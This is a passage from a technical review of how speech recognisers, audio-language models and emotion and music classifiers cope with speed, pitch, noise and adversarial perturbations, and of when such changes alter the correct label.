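| wav2vec 2.0 large | 9.7 | 42.4 | 16.6 | 31.1 |

Whisper large ranks first under ordinary changes and wav2vec 2.0 large ranks last. Under attacks computed for each utterance, wav2vec 2.0 large ranks first, losing 22.5 points less than Whisper large. The two rankings are only partly reversed, with a rank correlation of about −0.3, and Whisper base does badly in both. Under the single attack signal, Whisper large loses less than wav2vec 2.0 large.

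Nvidia's Canary shows that high accuracy on clean speech does not guarantee robustness. When Shah and colleagues ran their tests, Canary topped a public leaderboard on which Whisper large was tenth. But its normalised rise under special effects, which include changes of speed, tempo and pitch, was 15.0, against 2.8 for Whisper large. For echoes and room responses, the figures were 15.3 and 4.5. Canary did worst relative to Whisper on speed changes, pitch changes, echoes and measured room responses.

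Whisper's developers used no augmentation except SpecAugment. Shah and colleagues suspect that Whisper's training recordings already included soundtracks, music and many kinds of room. If so, its robustness comes from the variety of the data. Across the benchmark, the number of training hours had only a minor influence on robustness. Larger models tended to be more robust.

### How much of the split is real

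The gap between Whisper large and wav2vec 2.0 large under attack comes entirely from TEDLIUM. On LibriSpeech, attacks on individual utterances raised the WER by 43.6 points for Whisper and 44.3 for wav2vec 2.0. On TEDLIUM, the rises were 63.6 and 17.9. HuBERT XL's WER also rose far less on TEDLIUM (19.1 points) than on LibriSpeech (54.4). Shah and colleagues note this pattern without explaining it. wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT may resist attacks on talks, or the search for a harmful signal may have worked poorly there. A small rise after one kind of attack is consistent with either explanation.

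The Spanish results also show a split, but a smaller one than the increases in WER suggest. Attacks on individual utterances raised the WER of a small Spanish wav2vec 2.0 model by 33.8 points and that of Whisper large by 65.0. However, the small model already had a WER of 25.7 per cent on clean speech, so its WER under attack was about 60 per cent, compared with 71 for Whisper.

Shah and colleagues do not describe any of the models as adversarially trained, so the rankings can't show how adversarial training affects robustness to changes in speed. They do show that a model can rank higher on one kind of robustness than on the other. But the models differ in size, design and training data, so the rankings can't show which kind of training would produce either kind of robustness. Wav2vec 2.0 large, for example, was trained on 960 hours of speech and Whisper large on 680,000.

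Model design alone is unlikely to explain these results. Across the benchmark, CTC models lost the least under attack and did worse than the others under ordinary changes. But the two Parakeet models, one of which uses CTC, scored nearly the same as each other in both rankings, and the CTC version lost slightly more under attack.

Olivier and Raj made a closer comparison by matching Whisper with a Transformer of broadly similar size and design, trained only on LibriSpeech. These are WERs in per cent on LibriSpeech:

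| Model | Clean | White noise, 0 dB | Attack, 40 dB | Attack, 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech Transformer | 2.4 | 89.1 | 63.2 | 75.9 |
| Whisper small, multilingual | 2.0 | 52.0 | 61.5 | 75.4 |
| Whisper small, English only | 1.9 | 46.1 | 53.9 | 67.2 |
| Whisper large | 1.6 | 32.6 | 34.1 | 45.3 |

Whisper's far larger and more varied training set cut errors in white noise by more than a third, but the multilingual small model did no better under attack than the Transformer. Within the Whisper family, the large model did better both in noise and under attack. Robustness to noise and robustness to attack are therefore more likely to be partly independent than to trade off against each other. Olivier and Raj attacked only 75 utterances, so small differences in the last two columns mean little.

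Robustness to noise also makes it possible to defend a recogniser with randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input before recognition and so helps to drown out an attacker's signal. On multilingual Whisper base, this reduced the WER under the 35 dB attack from 90.3 to 35.6 per cent, but raised the WER without an attack from 3.4 to 9.6 per cent.

Pizzi and colleagues come nearer to a test of cause, because they changed the augmentation and kept each model's design the same. They trained four recognisers without augmentation, with speed changes of 5 per cent in either direction, and with speed changes, noise and reverberation together. Then they computed Carlini–Wagner attacks that tried to force a particular false transcript:

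| Recogniser | Attack success, no augmentation | Attack success, speed only | Attack success, speed, noise and reverberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| seq2seq, 5,000 fragments | 88.3% | 86.0% | 74.0% |
| seq2seq, 1,000 fragments | 98.3% | 99.6% | 96.0% |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |

By this measure, full augmentation noticeably helped the first recogniser but barely helped the others. For both seq2seq models, successful attacks also had to be 3 to 4 dB louder relative to the speech. For wav2vec 2.0, attacks had to be about 6 dB louder when the augmentation used speed changes alone, but adding noise and reverberation removed that benefit. Without repeated training runs, it's hard to know whether this is more than chance. Ordinary augmentation can evidently make attacks somewhat harder, but it came nowhere near stopping them.

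### Newer recognisers in noise

The models in these comparisons are no longer current, but *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025) reports results for two successors on LibriSpeech with added music and noise. Moderate noise hardly affects either model's WER on read speech. The new Canary's WER was 2.2 per cent with almost no noise, 2.3 at 10 dB, 5.1 at 0 dB and 19.4 at −5 dB. Parakeet's was 1.9, 2.2, 4.8 and 12.2 per cent at the same noise levels.

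*Mind the Accent Gap* (2026) compares newer recognisers on British speech addressed to financial voice assistants. The average WER was 6.0 per cent on clean speech, 9.8 with reverberation, 11.8 with noise, 12.9 over a simulated telephone line and 28.6 with several changes combined. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B was the most robust model overall. The tests did not include changes of speed or pitch.

Prior exposure to the test set may inflate some LibriSpeech scores. When Lebryk and colleagues silenced spoken numbers in its recordings, the most affected recognisers still wrote the correct number about 40 per cent of the time. Several recognisers did so slightly less often on audiobooks recorded in 2026.

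### Training on faster and slower copies

Ko and colleagues tried speed perturbation, the addition of training copies at 0.9 and 1.1 times the original speed, on five tasks:

| Task | Training data (hours) | WER before (%) | WER after (%) | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin broadcast news | 100 | 17.51 | 17.16 | 2.0% |
| TED talks | 118 | 17.9 | 17.2 | 3.9% |
| Telephone conversations | 300 | 20.7 | 19.3 | 6.7% |
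| Audiobooks | 960 | 12.93 | 12.51 | 3.2% |
| Distant speech | 5,500 | 30.8 | 30.7 | 0.3% |

The distant-speech recogniser had already trained on reverberant copies, which may have supplied enough variety. On the Mandarin task, training longer without the extra copies made the recogniser slightly worse, so longer training alone does not explain the gain from adding them.

A speed change alters both tempo and frequency, so Ko and colleagues also tested each separately on the telephone conversations, with about the same total amount of training. Changing only the tempo reduced the WER from 20.7 to 20.3 per cent. Changing only the frequencies, in a way that imitates longer and shorter throats, reduced it to 19.9, and changing the speed reduced it to 19.7. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from imitating different voices, not different speaking rates. These gains show that speed perturbation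 helps a recogniser generalise, but they don't measure how well it copes with fast talkers, because the test recordings were played at their normal speed.

Pizzi and colleagues found that speed augmentation helps little on noisy speech. With speed changes alone, the first seq2seq recogniser had a word error rate of 20.0 per cent there, no better than without augmentation. Its large improvement under full augmentation therefore came from the added noise and reverberation.

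A more direct approach trains a network to represent speech the same way when its timing changes. *SiamCTC* (2026) applies this to HuBERT and measures the phoneme error rate, which counts wrong speech sounds instead of wrong words. Ordinary HuBERT's error was 5.4 per cent at normal speed, 6.5 per cent at 0.8 times the speed and 6.3 per cent at 1.2 times. With the new training, it was 4.3 per cent at normal speed, under 4.6 per cent when slowed and 4.7 per cent at 1.2 times. The method improved accuracy overall and also reduced the error added by speeding up, from about 0.9 to 0.4 points.

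### Speech at one and a half times its speed

Larger changes still cause many errors. Jin, Srirag and Joshi (2026), in *PAREDA*, recorded people discussing research papers and tested three recent recognisers on the recordings at normal speed, at 1.5 times the speed and with white noise. These are WERs in per cent:

| Recogniser | Australian, normal | Australian, 1.5× | Australian, noise | Indian, normal | Indian, 1.5× | Indian, noise |
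|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper API | 18.2 | 26.0 | 22.5 | 9.6 | 14.8 | 14.7 |
| Phi-4 | 8.6 | 20.8 | 14.1 | 9.0 | 16.2 | 11.0 |
| CrisperWhisper | 5.1 | 25.6 | 10.9 | 4.1 | 17.1 | 9.5 |

CrisperWhisper's error rose fivefold on the Australian recordings and fourfold on the Indian ones. The speed change harmed all three recognisers more than the noise did, though only very slightly for Whisper on the Indian recordings. Jin and colleagues conclude that none of the three handles tempo reliably, and they recommend training with more tempo changes.

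The ranking at normal speed is uncertain because the researchers made the correct transcripts by editing CrisperWhisper's own output. This probably favours that model and makes its decline look steeper. Each accent also had only one speaker, so differences between the two columns may reflect the speakers as well as their accents. The researchers don't say whether the faster recordings kept their original pitch. If they didn't, the voices rose by seven semitones, and the errors reflect the change in pitch as well as tempo.

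Whisper's losses here seem inconsistent with the small rise in its errors under Speech Robust Bench's special effects, which include speeds up to double the original. The special-effects average also covers milder changes, such as extra bass, which explains part of the difference. The type of speech matters too. Audiobook readers and conference speakers usually talk clearly, so speeding them up may produce a rate that is common in conversation, while spontaneous discussion full of technical terms can be sped up less before recognition suffers.

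Katkov, Liotta and Vietti, in *ASR Systems Under Acoustic Challenges*, tested Whisper large-v3 and several other recognisers on short recordings by volunteers in English, Italian and German. Accuracy fell noticeably even at 0.9 and 1.1 times the original tempo, although people understand speech at those speeds without difficulty. Whisper, especially its smaller versions, sometimes wrote the same phrase over and over, which can inflate WER enormously. Whisper large-v3 did better than a Conformer-Transducer model on slowed speech but worse on sped-up speech.

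Katkov and colleagues found that nearly all the loss from pitch shifting appeared at the smallest shift they tried. They suggest that any shift makes a recording unlike the models' training data. But training sets contain many voices, whose pitches differ by much more than a small shift. Artefacts from the pitch-shifting software, which are present at every setting, could explain the result equally well.

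### Models that answer questions about speech

Audio-language models take in speech and reply to it, often without transcribing it first. Yang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *PolySpeech-100*, found that playing speech at 0.8 or 1.2 times its normal speed generally harmed these models' performance less than noise did. But Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VCB Bench*, found that sped-up speech was among the most damaging changes for the models they tested in Chinese. They tested this on only 46 recordings, which they sped up with software.

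Speaking rate can also affect how well a model learns from spoken examples. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which a model hears a few examples of a task before attempting it. Quickly spoken examples made the model perform substantially worse, while slow ones did not hurt its performance and occasionally improved it slightly.

In *Thinking with Sound* (2025), Audio Flamingo 3 named speakers' emotions with 48.3 per cent accuracy on ordinary recordings and 18.7 per cent on a set altered with noise, reverberation, pitch shifts and time-stretching. The lower figure combines all four changes, and naming an emotion depends on pitch and timing in a way that transcription does not.

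### People who talk fast

All of these speed tests used software or synthetic voices, but people who talk fast do not just shorten every sound equally. Zeng, Yin and Wang (2015), in *Learning speech rate in speech recognition*, note that an unusual rate changes the speech sounds as well as their timing. A recogniser that corrects only for timing will therefore still make mistakes.

In *Non linear time compression of clear and normal speech at high rates* (2019), listeners understood software-compressed normal speech better than naturally fast speech at the same rate. Even at three times the original rate, they misidentified only about a fifth of the words in the compressed normal speech. If recognisers behave like people in this respect, tests with artificial speeding overstate their accuracy on fast talkers. Tests that use simple speeding could also understate it, because simple speeding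 raises the pitch, a shift that natural fast speech generally lacks.

Recognisers may not use timing as people do, however. *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing* (2026) tests a method that changes the timing of speech to help second-language listeners tell similar words apart. The method barely helped Whisper. Stretching the whole sentence worked better, and reduced Whisper's error on the difficult words from 21.4 to 16.4 per cent. The test used only 73 sentences, and the improvement was only just statistically significant on the part of the test with one difficult word per sentence.

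## Changes that alter the right answer: emotion in speech and tuning in music

Playing a sentence faster doesn't change its words, so a speech recogniser should produce the same transcript at either speed. But people judge emotion partly by the speed and pitch of a voice. If a sad sentence sounds calm when played faster, a classifier that still labels it "sad" is wrong, even though a robustness test that keeps the original label will count that answer as correct.

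### What listeners noticed

Jaiswal and Mower Provost (2021), in *Best Practices for Noise-Based Augmentation to Improve the Performance of Emotion Recognition*, measured which changes leave the perceived emotion intact. They used IEMOCAP, a collection of about 10,000 utterances by ten actors. Its labels rate each utterance on activation, from calm to excited, and valence, from negative to positive. The researchers divided each scale into low, medium and high and chose 100 utterances from each of the nine combinations.

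They altered every utterance in ten ways, which gave 9,000 pairs of original and altered clips. Four of the alterations added background sounds such as rain, coughing or creaking doors. The other six were chosen at random from a list that included reverberation, fading, dropped letters, added laughter, and changes of speed and pitch. Three people listened to each pair and said whether the two clips had the same activation and valence, and the majority answer was used. Jaiswal's thesis, *Implicit Design Choices and Their Impact on Emotion Recognition Model Development* (2023), adds that 147 people in the United States took part. Anyone who reported a difference between two identical clips had to stop.

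The researchers also tested two networks trained on unaltered speech. One has convolutional and recurrent layers and takes mel features, and the other is a fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0. Each score averages the share of correct answers at each of the three levels, so guessing scores 0.33. The table gives the percentage of clips that sounded different on each emotional scale, smaller figure first, followed by the networks' scores. Changes that often altered the emotion have no scores because they make the original labels unreliable.

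| Change | Sounded different (%) | Convolutional, activation | Convolutional, valence | wav2vec 2.0, activation | wav2vec 2.0, valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Dropped letters | 0 and 1 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| One segment sped up | 0 and 1 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Indoor noise as loud as the voice | 0 and 2 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
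| Reverberation | 1 and 4 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Laughter added | 16 and 17 | – | – | – | – |
| Whole utterance at 1.25× speed | 3 and 13 | – | – | – | – |
| Whole utterance at 0.75× speed | 6 and 28 | – | – | – | – |
| Pitch × 1.25 | 7 and 22 | – | – | – | – |
| Pitch × 0.75 | 10 and 29 | – | – | – | – |

Listeners almost always heard the same emotion despite noise and reverberation, but both networks lost much of their accuracy. With reverberation, wav2vec 2.0 did little better than guessing. Training it on the other kinds of change raised its activation score in reverberation from 0.35 to 0.51, and including reverberation in training raised the score only to 0.55.

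Slowing a whole utterance or changing its pitch altered the perceived emotion in up to 29 per cent of clips. Most clips kept their perceived emotion even though the pitch changes were large, at about four semitones up and five down. The larger figures for speed and pitch are listed under activation in the paper but under valence in the thesis table, so it's unclear which scale changed more. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because raters who answered "same" could move on at once, while those who answered "different" got further questions. The researchers paid bonuses for time spent, partly to counter this.

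These results make some robustness scores hard to interpret. For example, Audio Flamingo 3 had low accuracy at naming emotions in a test that included changes of pitch and tempo, but some of the answers marked wrong may have correctly described how the altered voices sounded.

### Attacks that change the emotion

The same problem affects estimates of how easily an attacker can fool a classifier. Jaiswal and Mower Provost wrote a program that tries realistic changes on a recording, starting with weak ones, until the network's answer changes or the program runs out of attempts. It uses only the network's answers, not its gradients.

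With five attempts and no prior knowledge of the network's weaknesses, the program succeeded on 31 per cent of recordings when it could use any change and 22 per cent when it could use only changes that listeners ignored. With 25 attempts and knowledge of which changes worked best, the figures were 58 and 53 per cent. (The caption of the results table implies the opposite order, but the paper's text and the thesis both describe the restricted attack as weaker.) The restriction therefore hindered the program much less when it had more attempts and knew which changes worked best.

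Much of the weakness is therefore real. According to the thesis, an attacker limited to reverberation changed the convolutional network's activation label in 33 per cent of cases within five attempts. An attacker who could use every type of change succeeded in 29 per cent, presumably because it spent some attempts on less effective changes.

Doubtful labels can also make training look more successful than it is. When Jaiswal added every kind of change to both training and test data, the convolutional network's activation score rose from 0.40 to 0.66. With only the changes that listeners ignored, it rose from 0.50 to 0.60. Part of the larger gain comes from the network giving the original label to speech whose emotion has changed.

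### Genre and tuning

A music classifier can make the opposite mistake and rely on something that should not affect its answer. Qin and Lerch (2019), in *Tuning Frequency Dependency in Music Classification*, shifted the pitch of music by up to five semitones in each direction, in steps of about a fifth of a semitone. They tested a network with convolutional and recurrent layers on GTZAN, which has 1,000 clips in ten genres, and FMA-small, which has 8,000 clips in eight.

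Without any pitch shift, accuracy was 88.0 per cent on GTZAN and 61.9 per cent on FMA-small. Larger shifts generally lowered accuracy, probably because they change the sound of instruments and add artefacts. Accuracy also rose and fell in a regular cycle, peaking near every whole semitone and dipping halfway between.

This cycle shows that the network was using tuning. Most Western instruments play notes at frequencies of

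f_n = 440 · 2^(n/12) Hz,

where n is a whole number. Shifting a recording by s semitones moves its notes to 440 · 2^((n+s)/12). If s is a whole number, the notes land on other frequencies from the same list. An A at 440 Hz becomes an A sharp at 466 Hz, which is a normal note. With s = 0.5 it becomes 453 Hz, which falls between two notes on a piano. In the network's spectrogram, half a semitone at 1 kHz is about three quarters of a mel band, enough to change how energy divides between neighbouring bands.

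Tuning can help predict genre because synthesisers normally use 440 Hz as their reference, while the tuning of acoustic instruments varies. The cycle was strong for pop, slight for rock and absent for jazz. Qin and Lerch reviewed the code of the pitch-shifting software, since an artefact there could have caused a similar pattern, and found no special treatment of whole semitones. They assumed, without testing listeners, that people would assign the same genre after a small shift, which is hard to doubt for half a semitone.

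When they trained the network on music with the same fine range of shifts, the cycle disappeared and accuracy became roughly constant. They warn that training with the usual whole-semitone shifts could leave the dependence on tuning in place, because such shifts never change the tuning. Tests that use whole-semitone shifts can fail to reveal it for the same reason. Won and colleagues shifted their test music by exactly one semitone, so they might not have noticed if a tagger depended on tuning.

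### Tempo and the meaning of a label

Sturm (2016), in *The "Horse" Inside*, found a stronger dependence on tempo in a classifier that sorts ballroom music into seven dances. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from its questioners. The classifier uses features that describe how often sounds repeat within ten seconds, and it labelled 190 of 206 test recordings correctly.

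Sturm stretched each recording at constant pitch, one per cent at a time, until the classifier gave the answer he wanted. With stretches of at most 6 per cent, he could make accuracy perfect or reduce it to 14.3 per cent, the level of random guessing. Pitch shifts of up to 16 per cent had little effect. Sturm was searching for the worst case, so an accidental change of tempo would do less damage. When he applied 32 different stretches of up to 15 per cent to every recording, the classifier still recognised about two thirds of the waltzes and just under half of the cha-chas.

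He then played the classifier only bursts of noise at a steady rate. It confidently labelled these as dances, and the label depended on the rate. Accenting every third burst didn't make it more likely to choose the waltz, the only dance in the collection with three beats to a bar. A much simpler program that used only each recording's tempo, with some tempos halved or doubled, was right about as often as the full classifier.

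Whether this is a fault depends on what the labels mean. Competition rules require 120 to 128 beats a minute for a cha-cha and 124 to 132 for a tango. Speeding up a cha-cha by 5 per cent from 124 beats a minute takes it to 130, which is too fast for a competition cha-cha but acceptable for a tango. The change of tempo therefore alters the right answer if the label means "suitable for this competition", but it shouldn't if the label means a characteristic rhythm.

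Sturm argues for rhythm because the collection's creators wanted programs to learn rhythmic patterns, several of its recordings break the competition rules, and those rules determine what dancers may use rather than what a style is. Sturm and Flexer (2023), in *A Review of Validity and its Relationship to Music Information Research*, also treat tempo here as an accident of how the data were assembled. They cite a genre classifier that relied on sounds too low for people to hear, which can't plausibly be part of any genre. Qin and Lerch, by contrast, kept tempo fixed in their experiment because earlier research had found it relevant to genre.

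### Ranges that are too wide or too coarse

Both augmentation and adversarial training assume that the label y is still correct after the transformation T_θ, for every θ in the allowed range. If the range includes settings that change the right answer, training teaches the network to ignore real evidence. In emotion recognition, slowing speech to 0.75 of its original speed would make the label doubtful for up to 28 per cent of the altered clips.

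When a change in sound alters the correct label, training on the worst case can do more harm than random augmentation. Suppose a network judges emotion much as people do, and training allows any speed from 0.75 to 1.25 times the original. At a speed where people would hear a different emotion, the network gives the new answer, so its loss against the old label is high. The search for the worst case will therefore tend to select that speed. Random augmentation includes such speeds only by chance.

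Small norm-bounded perturbations mostly avoid changing the right answer, since a faint added signal rarely changes how a voice sounds. But they also leave intact many shortcuts that a classifier may rely on. Even a pitch shift of half a semitone, for example, changes the input far more than any sensible norm bound allows.

Pitch shifts of −2, −1, 1 and 2 semitones span four semitones but never alter the tuning, whereas random shifts between −0.5 and 0.5 semitones cover every possible tuning. For genre, the narrower range is therefore the better remedy for this shortcut. Qin and Lerch leave open whether a network should tolerate shifts of several semitones at all, and the narrower range avoids that question. If a music tagger has the tag "female vocal", for example, lowering a voice by five semitones could reasonably change the right answer.

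### Altered speech in health research

In *Quantifying Quanvolutional Neural Networks Robustness for Speech in Healthcare Applications*, Tran, Kashyap and Pathirana (2026) applied noise, pitch shifts, speed changes and time shifts to two collections of recordings. In one, two actresses speak 2,800 utterances, each expressing one of seven emotions. The other has 1,498 recordings of a sustained "ah" from people with and without voice disorders. The researchers compared ordinary convolutional networks with versions whose first layer simulates a small quantum circuit. They trained all the networks on unaltered sound and report no listening test of the altered recordings.

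The pitch shifts probably don't change the correct emotion labels. Even at the most severe level, about 95 per cent were smaller than 0.6 semitones, far below the four or five semitones in Jaiswal's study. Yet accuracy on "happy", which had been nearly perfect, fell to 69.7 per cent for the basic convolutional network and 78.1 per cent for a quantum version. Tran and colleagues attribute the drop to happy speech's reliance on raised pitch. But a shift of half a semitone hardly lowers a voice, so the networks were more likely responding to fine details of these two speakers or to traces of the pitch-shifting software.

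The noise results also look like real failures. At the highest noise level, accuracy on "neutral" fell from 99.9 per cent to 28.5 per cent for the basic network and 5.5 per cent for the quantum one, mostly because both networks classified it as "sad". Tran and colleagues put that level at an SNR of about 12 dB. Much louder noise rarely changed the emotion that Jaiswal's listeners heard, although that noise was everyday sound, not white noise.

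Speed is more doubtful. The program draws a factor

r = e^u, with u normally distributed around 0 with standard deviation ln(σ),

and σ runs from 1.05 to 1.3. At the top level, about a third of the recordings change speed by more than 25 per cent, beyond the point where Jaiswal's listeners often heard a different emotion. The program also cuts slowed recordings back to their original length, so they lose their endings. The quantum networks made between 6 and 18 per cent fewer errors than the basic one on the emotional speech with altered speed. With labels this uncertain, a gap of that size is weak evidence of better judgement.

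For the voice disorders, the label describes the person, so changing a recording cannot change the correct label, but it can change the evidence for it. Breathy voices contain extra noise, so adding noise to a healthy "ah" may make it resemble a breathy one. If a voice trembles five times a second, slowing the recording to 0.8 of its speed makes it tremble four times a second. If a network then gives a different answer, that answer may be reasonable for the altered sound even though it is wrong about the patient. Pitch shifts pose a similar problem for detectors of AI-generated music, since shifting the pitch cannot change who or what made the music.

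### Setting the range by listening

Jaiswal and Mower Provost advise against changing the speed of a whole emotional utterance by more than 5 per cent. This limit is stricter than the usual practice in speech recognition, where developers train on speech at 0.9 and 1.1 times the original speed. In the study by Tran and colleagues, nearly a third of the recordings exceed the limit even at the mildest level. The listening test covered only speeds of 0.75 and 1.25, so it supports caution but does not show that the limit should be 5 per cent.

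A test designed to find the limit would use several strengths of each change, for example speeds of 0.8, 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95 and their counterparts above 1. It would run roughly as follows:

1. Choose recordings from every class, with a range of speakers and lengths.
2. Prepare each recording at every strength, and keep some unaltered copies as a control.
3. Ask several people to label each version without hearing the original, and make sure that nobody hears two versions of the same recording.
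4. At each strength, calculate how often the majority label differs from the original one, and subtract the rate for the unaltered copies.
5. Set the limit at the greatest strength before this difference exceeds a tolerance chosen in advance.

Labelling each version separately takes more work than comparing pairs, but it measures the label directly. People who compare two clips may report a different emotion only because they notice that the sound is different. The unaltered copies are needed because people often disagree about emotion even when the sound hasn't changed.

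A test needs more recordings to support a smaller tolerance. If the true rate of changed labels were 5 per cent, the chance of finding none among 60 recordings would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6 per cent. Sixty recordings with no changes are therefore reasonable evidence that the rate is below 5 per cent. Jaiswal's study had about 270 clips for each direction of speed change, if the random choices came out evenly, which gives the figure of 28 per cent a margin of about 5 percentage points either way.

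The limits may differ by class and by direction of change. Slowing speech changed the perceived emotion about twice as often as speeding it up, so a symmetrical range would be too strict for speeding up or too loose for slowing down. Developers can still use recordings altered beyond the limit if they relabel them. Jaiswal's raters supplied new labels whenever they heard a difference, and they generally rated speech with raised pitch as more excited and speech with lowered pitch as calmer. For voice disorders, the raters would need to be clinicians, who could judge whether an altered recording still contains enough evidence for a diagnosis.
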